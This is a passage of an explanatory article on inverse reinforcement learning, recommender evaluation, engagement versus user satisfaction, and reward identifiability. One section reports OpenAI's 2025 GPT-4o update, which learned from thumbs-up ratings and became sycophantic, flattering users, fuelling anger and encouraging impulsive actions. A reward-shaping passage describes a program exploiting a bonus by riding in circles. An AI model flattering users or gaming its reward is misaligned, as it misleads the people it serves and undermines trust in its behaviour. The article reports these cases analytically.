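The formulas make it possible to check the case that motivates the method. The gap between the two rewards is

r(s, click) − r(s, skip) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + β(V after skipping − V after clicking)

where p is the share of users who click. Suppose that 60 in 100 click on each of two headlines. After the honest one, V is the same whether or not they clicked. The misleading one spoils their mood, so V is lower by 1 if they clicked. With β = 0.9, the reward gap is 0.41 for the honest headline and 0.41 + 0.9 = 1.31 for the misleading one.

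The misleading headline gets the higher reward because of the assumption that users plan ahead. Under that assumption, users who know that a click will spoil the rest of the session and click anyway must enjoy the article a great deal. But the reader in the researchers' example clicked because she *didn't* know what the article would be like. With κ = 0.2, minimising the total loss would give the honest headline a predicted click probability of 0.62 and the misleading one 0.66, so the misleading one would rank first.

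The model can still learn something from what people do next. If users who have just read a misleading article click on only 10 in 100 similar headlines, and later values are equal, the reward gap in that state is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. But an ordinary click predictor that uses history would also learn to predict few clicks there. Whether the method detects regret in practice depends on how these two effects balance in real data, and the published experiments don't isolate either one.

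### What the experiments found

The first tests used Amazon reviews of books and electronics from 1996 to 2014. The researchers treated each review as a user action and tested how well recommenders predicted whether a user would write one. They added the mental reward to eight existing recommenders and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC rose for every recommender on both datasets, but by only about 0.006 on average.

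The gains were much larger on a second measure, normalised capped importance sampling (NCIS), which is meant to approximate online performance. NCIS rose by 9% to 64% on the book data. It favours models that are likely to follow long user histories, so it reflects continued activity more than satisfaction. Most of the improvement came from IRL without the ten-value addition. For the DIN recommender, the score on books rose from 2.13 to 3.17 with ordinary inverse soft-Q learning and to 3.22 with the full method.

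The second set of tests used Virtual Taobao, a simulator of shoppers on Alibaba's retail site. The researchers collected 100,000 simulated sessions with click-through rates above 50%, learned a mental reward from them, and added it to the reward of two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. The average click-through rate rose from 54% to 68% with PPO and from 71% to 91% with SAC. These gains are large, but the researchers chose demonstrations with many clicks and then measured clicks, so the result shows that the learned reward helps to produce more sessions like the demonstrations. It can't show whether the reward detects dissatisfaction after a click, which the method was designed to do.

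The researchers write that it is "almost impossible" to evaluate the mental reward directly, because nobody has recorded the true values. In one of their two indirect checks, the average reward on the book data falls over the first ten steps, which they interpret as users getting tired. But each step in this dataset is a review, and a person's tenth review may come years after the first, so tiredness with a recommender is an unlikely explanation.

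In the other check, a noticeable share of the responses that users chose had low rewards. The researchers take this as a sign of a mismatch between users' actions and their real preferences, but a logit model would produce some low-reward choices even without such a mismatch.

The last test ran on an unnamed short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. For seven days, it compared a recommender trained to predict clicks with a version that added the alignment loss. Average viewing time was about 7% higher with the mental reward. The researchers conclude that the method improves the overall quality of recommendations.

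A gain of 7% is large compared with Kuaishou's results, but part of it may be due to the baseline, which had learned only from clicks. A model trained directly to predict viewing time might have achieved a similar gain without any theory of satisfaction. The researchers don't report that comparison or give a margin of error for the online test.

The choice of outcome is a more basic problem. The researchers introduced the mental reward because implicit feedback can misrepresent what people want, but then judged it by viewing time, which is also implicit feedback. People might watch longer because they are more satisfied or because the new recommender is better at holding their attention. In their discussion of limitations, the researchers propose large-scale human studies to evaluate the reward.

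### Other models of users

*Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (2019), by Xinshi Chen and colleagues, was an earlier attempt to treat users as agents, and it did more to account for exposure. It models a person who sees a page of items and picks one or none, so an item that was never on the page doesn't count as rejected. The researchers learned the reward through adversarial training, as Zhao and Liang did for Shanghai taxis, then used the model as a simulated user to train a recommender.

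Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2020), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, used *revealed preference* tests from economics to first check whether any reward could explain the data, a step most IRL studies skip. In the simplest version, a shopper who buys A when B is cheaper, and B when A is cheaper, can't be maximising one fixed utility that increases with every good. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains that data which pass the test yield a set of possible utilities, and argues that picking a single one isn't useful.

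The YouTube study assumes that paying attention takes effort, so viewers may act on partial information about a video and still count as rational. In most groups of users, commenting behaviour was consistent with maximising utility under this assumption, and the model also predicted comments well. Allowing for limited attention makes the theory more realistic but also makes the rationality test easier to pass.

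IRL can also describe behaviour without any claim about satisfaction. Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025), in *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied MaxEnt with a neural network to 5.9 million interactions on Reddit, with 662 users in the final sample. They compared the resulting policies to find people who behave alike, which only requires the policies to summarise behaviour accurately. Some users acted very similarly in discussions of football and of video games, and one group seemed to spend its time disagreeing with others.

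*GraphRAG-IRL* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines IRL with a large language model. It learns a reward for each user and candidate item, then uses the language model to reorder the top of the list. The IRL step has no future values, so it reduces to the logit over a list of options. Compared with supervised models that score each item separately, this step improved NDCG@10 by 15.7% on film ratings from MovieLens and 16.6% on clicks from Kuaishou. NDCG@10 measures ranking quality, giving more credit the nearer the right item is to the top of a list of ten. Reordering by the language model added another 4% to 6% on the Kuaishou data.

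For each choice, the training list contains the item the user liked and a random sample of other items, which the user may never have seen. The model treats these other items as rejected, whereas a model of drivers compares the chosen road with roads that were at least physically available. Random sampling can work well for ranking, but it weakens the claim that the reward explains a decision.

*Beyond Static LLM Policies* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) takes its demonstrations from a language model instead of from users. The language model recommends items in a simulated environment, and adversarial training rewards a smaller, faster policy for choices that resemble the language model's. The method beat earlier reinforcement learning recommenders on two benchmark datasets. The learned reward reflects the language model's predictions of what users would like, so it is only as accurate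 as those predictions.

*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numerical reward with written statements about what a shopper believes and wants. A language model reconstructs which options were visible on an Amazon page, because choosing one scent of air freshener, for example, is better evidence of what the shopper wants when the other scents were on the same screen. The model also suggests several explanations for each action, and the system combines these into a profile of the shopper.

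The researchers compared the profiles with interviews, personality assessments and surveys of shopping attitudes from the same people. In prediction tasks, the inferred profiles did at least as well as profiles built from the interviews. This checks the inferences against data from outside the click log, though it doesn't prove that each stated belief is correct. The mental reward model has not yet had such a check.

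## What do gains in engagement show about users?

MTRec evaluated its mental reward with an A/B test, in which viewing time rose by 7%. Because A/B tests assign users at random, a difference between two large groups almost certainly comes from the new system.

But the result applies only to the behaviour the company measured, the users in the test and the days it ran. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people watch a feed for 50 minutes a day and are glad afterwards that they spent 40 of those minutes on it. A new recommender raises viewing by 7%, to 53.5 minutes. The 40 minutes would rise to 43.5 if all the extra viewing was worthwhile and stay the same if none of it was. They could fall to 36 if the new system replaced some videos people valued with ones that were merely hard to stop watching. The test would show the same 7% gain in all three cases.

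An ordinary A/B test also leaves out people who don't use the service. If a navigation app sends its users down a side street, they may arrive sooner, but their arrival times don't reflect the extra traffic for the people who live there.

### Short tests and long ones

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on public evidence, leaked company documents and the experience of people from seven large platforms. It reports that companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Companies may also keep a *holdout group*, which doesn't get the new features, and compare it with everyone else over 6 to 12 months.

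Longer tests show that ranking by predicted engagement makes people use a service more. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed, and over three months their time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter has kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets per day than other users. Predicted engagement may not explain the whole difference, because the ordinary feeds in such experiments also use many other signals, including measures of quality.

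*Retention*, or whether people keep coming back, is probably better evidence of satisfaction than a click, because a person who is disappointed every day can stop opening the app. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper said that actions that take effort or show clear intent, such as writing a long comment, following an account or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for retention. X's formula gives bookmarks no weight, according to Mick's reading of it.

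Short-term engagement and retention can move in opposite directions. Facebook once removed several quality signals, including its penalties for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the holdout group. In both cases, a two-week test would probably have favoured the lower-quality content.

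Companies know this, which gives them a commercial reason to care about more than clicks. Writing in Lawfare, people who have worked at and studied some of the largest platforms reject the idea that companies rank posts by engagement alone. They argue that people have to enjoy a platform for it to last. The Facebook and YouTube results support them, at least where low-quality content eventually drives people away. Retention measures satisfaction less well if people keep returning for other reasons.

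### Do people like what they engage with?

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows get more engagement, even when people say afterwards that they don't like them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking had a similar problem. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

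The ranked tweets scored 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than the recent ones. An SD measures how widely a set of ratings varies. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52 times in 100. Among political tweets, the ranked ones scored 0.18 SD lower, so by the same assumption they would be rated higher only about 45 times in 100. The ranked political tweets also expressed much more anger, and readers said they felt angrier after reading them.

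Twitter's own A/B tests had already found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. By users' own account, a feed that substantially increased use was only slightly better than one with no ranking, and its political tweets were worse. But Milli and colleagues didn't measure how long their participants used Twitter, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users as a whole. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer study described by Stanford University (2026), compares X's feed with people's values instead of their ratings of single posts. It found that the content of the For You feed is misaligned with the personal values that users say they hold.

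Field experiments can measure engagement and other outcomes in the same people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being.

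That could mean the extra use did people no good, but this part of the experiment included only about 1,200 people. A simple comparison of two groups of 600 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 SD or more, so it could easily miss a modest benefit or harm. The researchers did find that the algorithm moved people's views on policy and political news by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, a change that a company tracking engagement would miss.

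*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer experiment, with a final sample of 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. It used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, and compared five new rankings with the platforms' own. Four of the new rankings aimed to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, for example by promoting posts that both sides would value. The fifth added reliable news to make people better informed. On average, hostility fell slightly (0.027 SD).

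Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. An index of the quality of people's recent experiences on social media fell by 0.038 SD, and there was no detectable effect on well-being. Most of the decline in the index came from two rankings, one that added news and one that showed people posts contradicting political stereotypes. Both seem to have increased time on X. The index isn't specific to X, so these results don't prove that people spent longer there while enjoying it less, but they do show why a company shouldn't infer enjoyment from time spent.

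The results from X also suggest that its existing ranking wasn't maximising time spent. If so, some changes could increase both engagement and satisfaction. An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, gives some support for this. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 active US users who identified as Democrats or Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks, also around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of toxic posts and of people who post constantly.

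After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed showed people far more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one, nearly 80% more after the election. But people with the engagement feed didn't post, like or share significantly more or less than people with the other feeds. So removing the most toxic content seems to have had little effect on posting, liking and sharing.

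### The GPT-4o update

Asking users directly whether they like something can also mislead, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' response and launched the model.

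The new model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the launch. The company thinks the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

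A thumbs-up indicates satisfaction more directly than a click or a minute of viewing does. But people give it right after reading an answer, before acting on its advice. The A/B test may have correctly shown that users liked the answers, but OpenAI had no test for the problem that made it withdraw the model.

### Time people would rather not have spent

Someone may enjoy each video in a feed and still wish they had gone to bed an hour earlier. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested how much more people use their phones than they would have chosen in advance. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded the participants' time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

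In one experiment, researchers gave a random group of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't lift it on the spot. Using the tool was optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept such limits until the end of the experiment. Compared with people who didn't have the tool, they used the six apps studied for 22 fewer minutes a day on average across the whole group, a drop of 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the tool. If a company that owned one of these apps had tested the tool and looked only at time spent, it would have judged the tool a failure.

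The researchers also paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This reduced use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. The lasting effect suggests that use is partly a habit, so extra viewing today leads to extra viewing later. Retention can therefore rise because of habit, even if satisfaction doesn't.

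The researchers combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The 22-minute figure is safer, because the rest of the 48 minutes depends on the model's assumptions about how habits grow and fade. Even 22 minutes may be high for a typical app with a time-limit button, because the researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use. But the estimated effect of self-control problems grew when the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble the US population.

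The 31% is an average over all use, so it may not apply to the use a new feature adds. If the feature adds three minutes a day, people might want all three or none of them.

People can overuse apps and still be better off with them. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that US social media users together lose about $20 billion a year to self-control problems. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its US users. But standard estimates of a product's value to its users hold everyone else's use fixed, which makes a large difference for social media.

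### What if everyone left?

A student who quits Instagram alone may miss party invitations because all her friends are still there. If they all quit together, the invitations would reach her some other way. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured in money how more than 1,000 US college students valued quitting alone and quitting together. The experiment was first published in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025).

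The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate an app for four weeks. They said they would later offer some students a random amount to do it, but only if that amount was at least what the student had asked for. This gave students a reason to answer honestly. A student who would do it for $40 but asked for $60 would miss out on an offer of $50.

The average answers from current users were:

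| Who deactivates the app for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, with other participants at the university also asked to | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The students valued their own access, but on average they would have paid to remove the app for everyone, including themselves. Students who didn't use the app would have paid even more. Among users who wished the app didn't exist but kept using it, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram.

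An ordinary A/B test changes the app for some people while most of their friends keep the old version, so it resembles the situation in the first row. If a new feature, such as posts that disappear after a day, makes people miss more when they stay away, they may open the app more often and be worse off. The company would see higher engagement and retention, and would even find that people want more money to give up the app while others keep it.

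The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app on campus, so the average of −$6 doesn't describe most of them. For TikTok, the figure was 60%. But when the researchers asked users whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. The two methods therefore give opposite results about which app has more unwilling users. College students may also feel more pressure to be on these platforms than older people do.

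The researchers included Maps, a non-social app, for comparison. Only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without it. Routine use of a navigation app is therefore much better evidence that people are glad it exists, though it doesn't show that they like the routes.

### How large a gain would be enough?

An increase in viewing time, however large, does not by itself show that users are better served, because habit, weak self-control and fear of missing out can also increase viewing. A company also has to find out whether people are glad of the extra time, which is harder when the gain is small. In the invented feed, people were glad of 40 of their 50 minutes, or 80%. If they regretted all of the extra 3.5 minutes, this share would fall to about 75%. If the company asked each user about one random minute of viewing and got honest answers, it would need about 1,000 answers from each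 group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Most real gains are much smaller. One version of OneRec increased time spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.54%. The same gain in the invented feed would add 16 seconds a day, and if people regretted all 16, the share would fall from 80% to 79.6%. Detecting that drop would take about 137,000 answers from each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many, but few outside researchers could.

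General well-being is usually too broad a measure to detect the effects of ranking changes. Cunningham and colleagues report that these changes typically move it by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Allcott and colleagues found that paying people to cut their use by almost an hour a day raised well-being by 0.09 SD. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people in each group, so finding no change in a smaller test is little evidence about whether a new ranking is good or bad for people.

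In 2018, Facebook began to favour posts likely to lead to "meaningful social interactions". It then surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. If the groups were of equal size, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.02 SD, so any real effect was probably very small. In another test that year, the new ranking increased the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. This gain is modest, but it is more direct evidence of satisfaction than a much larger rise in viewing time would be.

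A company that claims a new feed serves people better should be able to show that the feed increases the total time people are glad to have spent, by more than the margin of error. The test should last at least three months, since YouTube's watch time took about that long to recover. If people use the service mainly because their friends do, the company should also give the new feed to whole campuses or towns and compare them with others that keep the old one.

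Users can be better served even when their viewing time falls. Suppose the invented feed's users cut their viewing from 50 minutes to 45, but the minutes they were glad of rose from 40 to 42. The usual A/B test would record this as a 10% loss.

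## Can any amount of behaviour single out one reward?

IRL is meant to infer the reward that explains people's clicks and trips. With enough data, a company can measure almost exactly how often people make each choice, but many different rewards may imply the same choices. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Behavioural logs usually don't make the reward identifiable, even if the analyst knows exactly how rewards lead to choices. This matters for some uses of a reward but not for others, depending on whether the use requires knowing which of the possible rewards is the true one.

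### Moving reward along a route

A driver can get from home to the hospital by a bridge or a tunnel. The table gives two different sets of invented rewards for the four roads involved, both of which would produce exactly the same choices.

| Road | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to the bridge | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| Bridge | −6 | +2 | −4 |
| Home to the tunnel | −7 | +4 | −3 |
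| Tunnel | −4 | −5 | −9 |
| Whole route by bridge | −10 | −1 | −11 |
| Whole route by tunnel | −11 | −1 | −12 |

The changes come from giving each place a number f: 0 at home, −3 at the bridge entrance, 4 at the tunnel entrance and −1 at the hospital. Each road's reward changes by f(next place) − f(this place). Along a route, the numbers for the places in between cancel, so the total reward of either route changes by f(hospital) − f(home), or −1. The bridge route is still 1 point better, so the logit still predicts that 73 drivers in 100 will take it.

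Altitude behaves in the same way. Every route from home to the hospital has the same net climb, so if drivers lost a point for each metre up and gained one for each metre down, we couldn't detect this from any set of trips. Trips to other destinations wouldn't help, because the altitudes between the start and the end cancel there too.

This is harmless for directions, because a search with either set of rewards returns the same route between any two places. But the score of a single road means little. The tunnel scores better than the bridge under the original rewards (−4 against −6) and much worse under the new ones (−9 against −4). The trips determine only the differences in total reward between routes that start and end at the same places.

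The toll example didn't have this problem because the same two weights applied to every road, so reward couldn't be shifted from one road to the next. Such a restriction can single out the right reward, but only if it is true. Most of Google's gain in match rate came from giving roads separate numbers, with no such restriction. Google's training settles on one set of numbers because it favours small corrections to the old hand-tuned values, but many other sets would fit drivers' choices equally well. When engineers inspect a road with a large correction, as Barnes recommends, the correction they see depends partly on this preference.

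### Reward shaping

The standard result on such changes comes from research on *reward shaping*, in which engineers add extra rewards during training to help a program learn faster. Reward shaping can go wrong. Klassen (2016) gives an example in slides on the main paper about it, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles near the start. If the program loses 1 point for every step and earns a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a lap with two steps in each direction gives it a net gain of 2 points.

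Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which bonuses are safe. Let F(s, a, s′) be the extra reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. If

F(s, a, s′) = β f(s′) − f(s)

for some function f of the state, then exactly the same policies are optimal with and without the bonus. For trips with no discount, β is 1 and this is the change in the table. The paper also proves a converse. If F doesn't have this form, there are decision problems in which it leads to a worse policy, as judged by the original reward. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe.

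The proof that shaping is safe starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value Q of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting f(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting β f(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − f(s) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + β f(s′) − f(s) + β max (Q(s′, a′) − f(s′)) ]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − f in place of Q. Every action available in state s has lost the same amount, f(s), so the best action is still the best. The gaps between actions are also the same, and the argument works equally well with the soft maximum from MaxEnt, so logit probabilities don't change either.

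According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, Evan Porteus had published a similar result in 1975. The notes also point out that the converse assumes a rich enough set of possible transitions. In a single road network, other changes to the reward may also have no visible effect on behaviour, especially if drivers always take the best route.

### Strong preferences or careful choices?

Logged choices also can't separate the size of the rewards from the amount of noise in people's decisions. If λ is the amount of noise, the logit makes a route's probability proportional to exp(total reward / λ). In the toll example, λ was 1, and the estimates were 0.256 points for a minute and 1.43 for the toll. If λ is 2, estimates of 0.512 and 2.86 give the same probabilities. The toll is worth 5.6 minutes in both cases because the ratio of the two estimates is the same.

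Comparisons between groups are less reliable. If the estimated weights are twice as large in one city as in another, drivers in the first city may care twice as much about time and tolls, or they may choose more consistently. The data could also describe the first city's roads better, so that less of the variation in drivers' choices is attributed to noise.

An operator that adds its own terms to a learned reward has to be careful for the same reason. An emissions penalty of 2 points equals 7.8 minutes of driving if the reward subtracts 0.256 points per minute, but only 3.9 minutes if it subtracts 0.512. Setting the penalty in minutes of driving avoids this problem.

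### How much is left open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains if the analyst already knows λ, the discount factor and the transitions. Choose any number v(s) for every state. Then exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and has those numbers as its values:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − β E[v(s′)]

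The log supplies the policy π, but the value function v can be anything. A person's choice depends on the immediate reward plus the value of where that choice leads, and the log shows only the combined effect.

Counting also shows that no amount of behaviour can single out one reward. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the log supplies only n(k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers undetermined. Google's network has about 200 million segments (states) and 360 million connections between them (actions), so even unlimited trips would provide only about 160 million independent facts about 360 million numbers.

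If drivers always chose the best route, the log would show even less. It would show which route is best but not by how much. Krishnamurthy makes the same point about revealed-preference tests in economics, where any transformation that keeps the order of the options fits the data equally well. Cao and colleagues note that a constant reward would also fit the log, since it makes every action optimal.

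### What a second environment adds

Data from people who want the same things but face different circumstances can separate immediate rewards from later ones. Imagine a feed where viewers choose between a lecture and a comedy clip, then leave. Let d be the lecture's advantage while watching and D its advantage the next day. Patient viewers, with a discount factor of 0.9, choose each option half the time. Impatient ones, with a factor of 0.5, choose the lecture 31 times in 100. Under the logit with λ = 1,

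d + 0.9D = ln(50/50) = 0

d + 0.5D = ln(31/69) ≈ −0.8

so D is 2 and d is −1.8. The lecture is much less fun than the clip, but viewers are glad of it the next day. The patient viewers alone could not have revealed this. Their choices would look exactly the same if the two videos were equally good at both times.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. Two groups with the same reward but different discount factors or transitions identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the two environments differ enough. The condition is that the equation

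f(s) − β₁ E₁[f(s′)] = g(s) − β₂ E₂[g(s′)]

can hold for all states and actions only if f or g is constant. Otherwise, some shaping in one environment has the same effect on the reward as some shaping in the other. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the shaped and unshaped rewards then fit the behaviour in both.

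Small differences between environments help little in practice. If the discount factors in the video example were 0.90 and 0.88, an error of 1 percentage point in one group's share would change the estimate of D by about 2. With factors of 0.90 and 0.50, the same error would change it by only about 0.1. The analyst also has to know the discount factors and be confident that patient and impatient viewers enjoy the same things.

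A log doesn't reveal the discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, cite a proof by Charles Manski that every model in which people look ahead predicts the same behaviour as some model in which they don't. In the video example, viewers who ignore the future and find the two videos equally enjoyable would behave just like the patient viewers.

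A known deadline can also help. At the last step, only the immediate reward and the final outcome matter, so an analyst who knows what that outcome is worth can infer the differences between immediate rewards directly from the last choice. Cao and colleagues prove that choices at different distances from the deadline can then identify a reward that stays the same over time, again up to a constant, provided the person can reach every state and the possible sequences of actions are varied enough. This approach fits a feed poorly because sessions have no fixed end.

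On a road network, observing route choices for a new destination or after a road closure doesn't show which of the table's two sets of rewards is right. The numbers f still cancel on every remaining route, so both sets imply the same choices. Both therefore predict the effects of a closure equally well, and making those predictions doesn't require knowing which set is right.

### Questions with an answer anyway

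A company doesn't need to identify the true reward if every reward that fits its data would lead to the same result in its application. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. For each kind of data, they describe the set of changes to the reward that would leave the data unchanged. The data are sufficient for an application if none of those changes affects its result.

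When people make noisy choices of the kind that MaxEnt or Bayesian IRL assumes, their behaviour cannot reveal two kinds of change to the reward. One is shaping. The other changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. For instance, suppose a turn is equally likely to lead to a clear road (−2) or a traffic jam (−10), so its average reward is −6. Drivers would behave the same way if both outcomes scored −6, or if the clear road scored 10 and the jam −22. Neither kind of change affects the best policy in the same environment, so a company can safely use the learned reward to find that policy.

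The same reward may be useless after the odds change. Suppose new traffic lights reduce the chance of a jam to 10%. The average reward is then −2.8 with the original rewards, −6 if both outcomes score −6, and 6.8 with the last pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value in the new environment. The proof depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome, so it doesn't apply to Google's model, where every turn leads to a known road. It could apply to a feed, where a click may lead to a good article or a bad one.

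Their results also show that some kinds of data narrow down the reward more than a log does. If people compare short sequences of events, including single steps, and their mistakes follow the logit, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. But collecting this data requires people to answer questions, and the result depends heavily on the exact form of their mistakes.

Economists had already studied the same ambiguity in work such as Rust's model of bus engine replacement. Magnac and Thesmar showed that the data determine every payoff once the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action. If any of these assumptions changes, a different set of payoffs fits the data equally well.

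Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, asked which predictions survive this. They call a prediction *identified* if every set of payoffs that fits the data leads to it. Among their results and earlier ones they build on are these:

| Change | Is the predicted behaviour identified? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to a payoff | Yes |
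| Removing an option | Yes, with an extra condition if states disappear too |
| Changing a payoff by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Giving one group another group's payoffs | Only in special cases |
| Changing how actions lead to future states | Generally not |

The bridge and tunnel example shows why the effect of a percentage change is harder to predict than that of a fixed change. If an improvement adds 2 points to the tunnel's reward, both sets of rewards predict that the share of drivers using the bridge will fall from 73% to 27%. If the improvement instead halves the tunnel's penalty, the original rewards again predict 27%, because cutting the penalty from 4 to 2 also adds 2 points. But the new rewards predict that the share will fall to 3%, because the penalty drops from 9 to 4.5.

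Kalouptsidi and colleagues describe a similar error in models of companies entering a market. A company pays to enter, has fixed costs while it operates and recovers some scrap value when it leaves. Data on entry and exit can't separate these three amounts, so researchers often set one to zero. With fixed costs at zero, staying in the market looks very profitable, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values have to be high to explain the observed decisions. The model fits the data well but exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs. With scrap value set to zero instead, the predicted effect may even be in the wrong direction.

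Kalouptsidi and colleagues also examined the problem using real data on whether American farmers plant crops on their fields. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero. They added farmland resale prices, which indicate the value v of owning a field in a given state. Choices alone don't determine v. The prices led them to reject the earlier assumption. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predict responses in opposite directions to a higher cost of replanting, such as one caused by a fertiliser tax. A map company can't make the same check because there is no market price for being at a particular junction.

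Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that a model may identify what people will do after a change without identifying how much better or worse off they will be. In the road example, though, closing the bridge lowers V at home by 1.3 points with either set of rewards, so we can tell from the data how much worse off the closure makes drivers who still make the trip. But V at home before the closure is −9.7 with the original rewards and −10.7 with the new ones. This gap can be different for every starting point, so we can't tell from the trips whether people in one neighbourhood have better access to the hospital than people in another.

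### When the choice model is unknown

All these results assume that the analyst knows how people turn rewards into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It uses the term *planner* for the process that turns a reward into a policy, including every bias and mistake. The analyst has to infer both the reward and the planner from behaviour alone.

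For a driver who always takes the fastest road, these pairs all fit:

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| To arrive as early as possible | Picks the best route |
| To arrive as late as possible | Picks the worst route |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the fastest road regardless |
| To make exactly the turns she makes | Picks whichever turn scores highest now |

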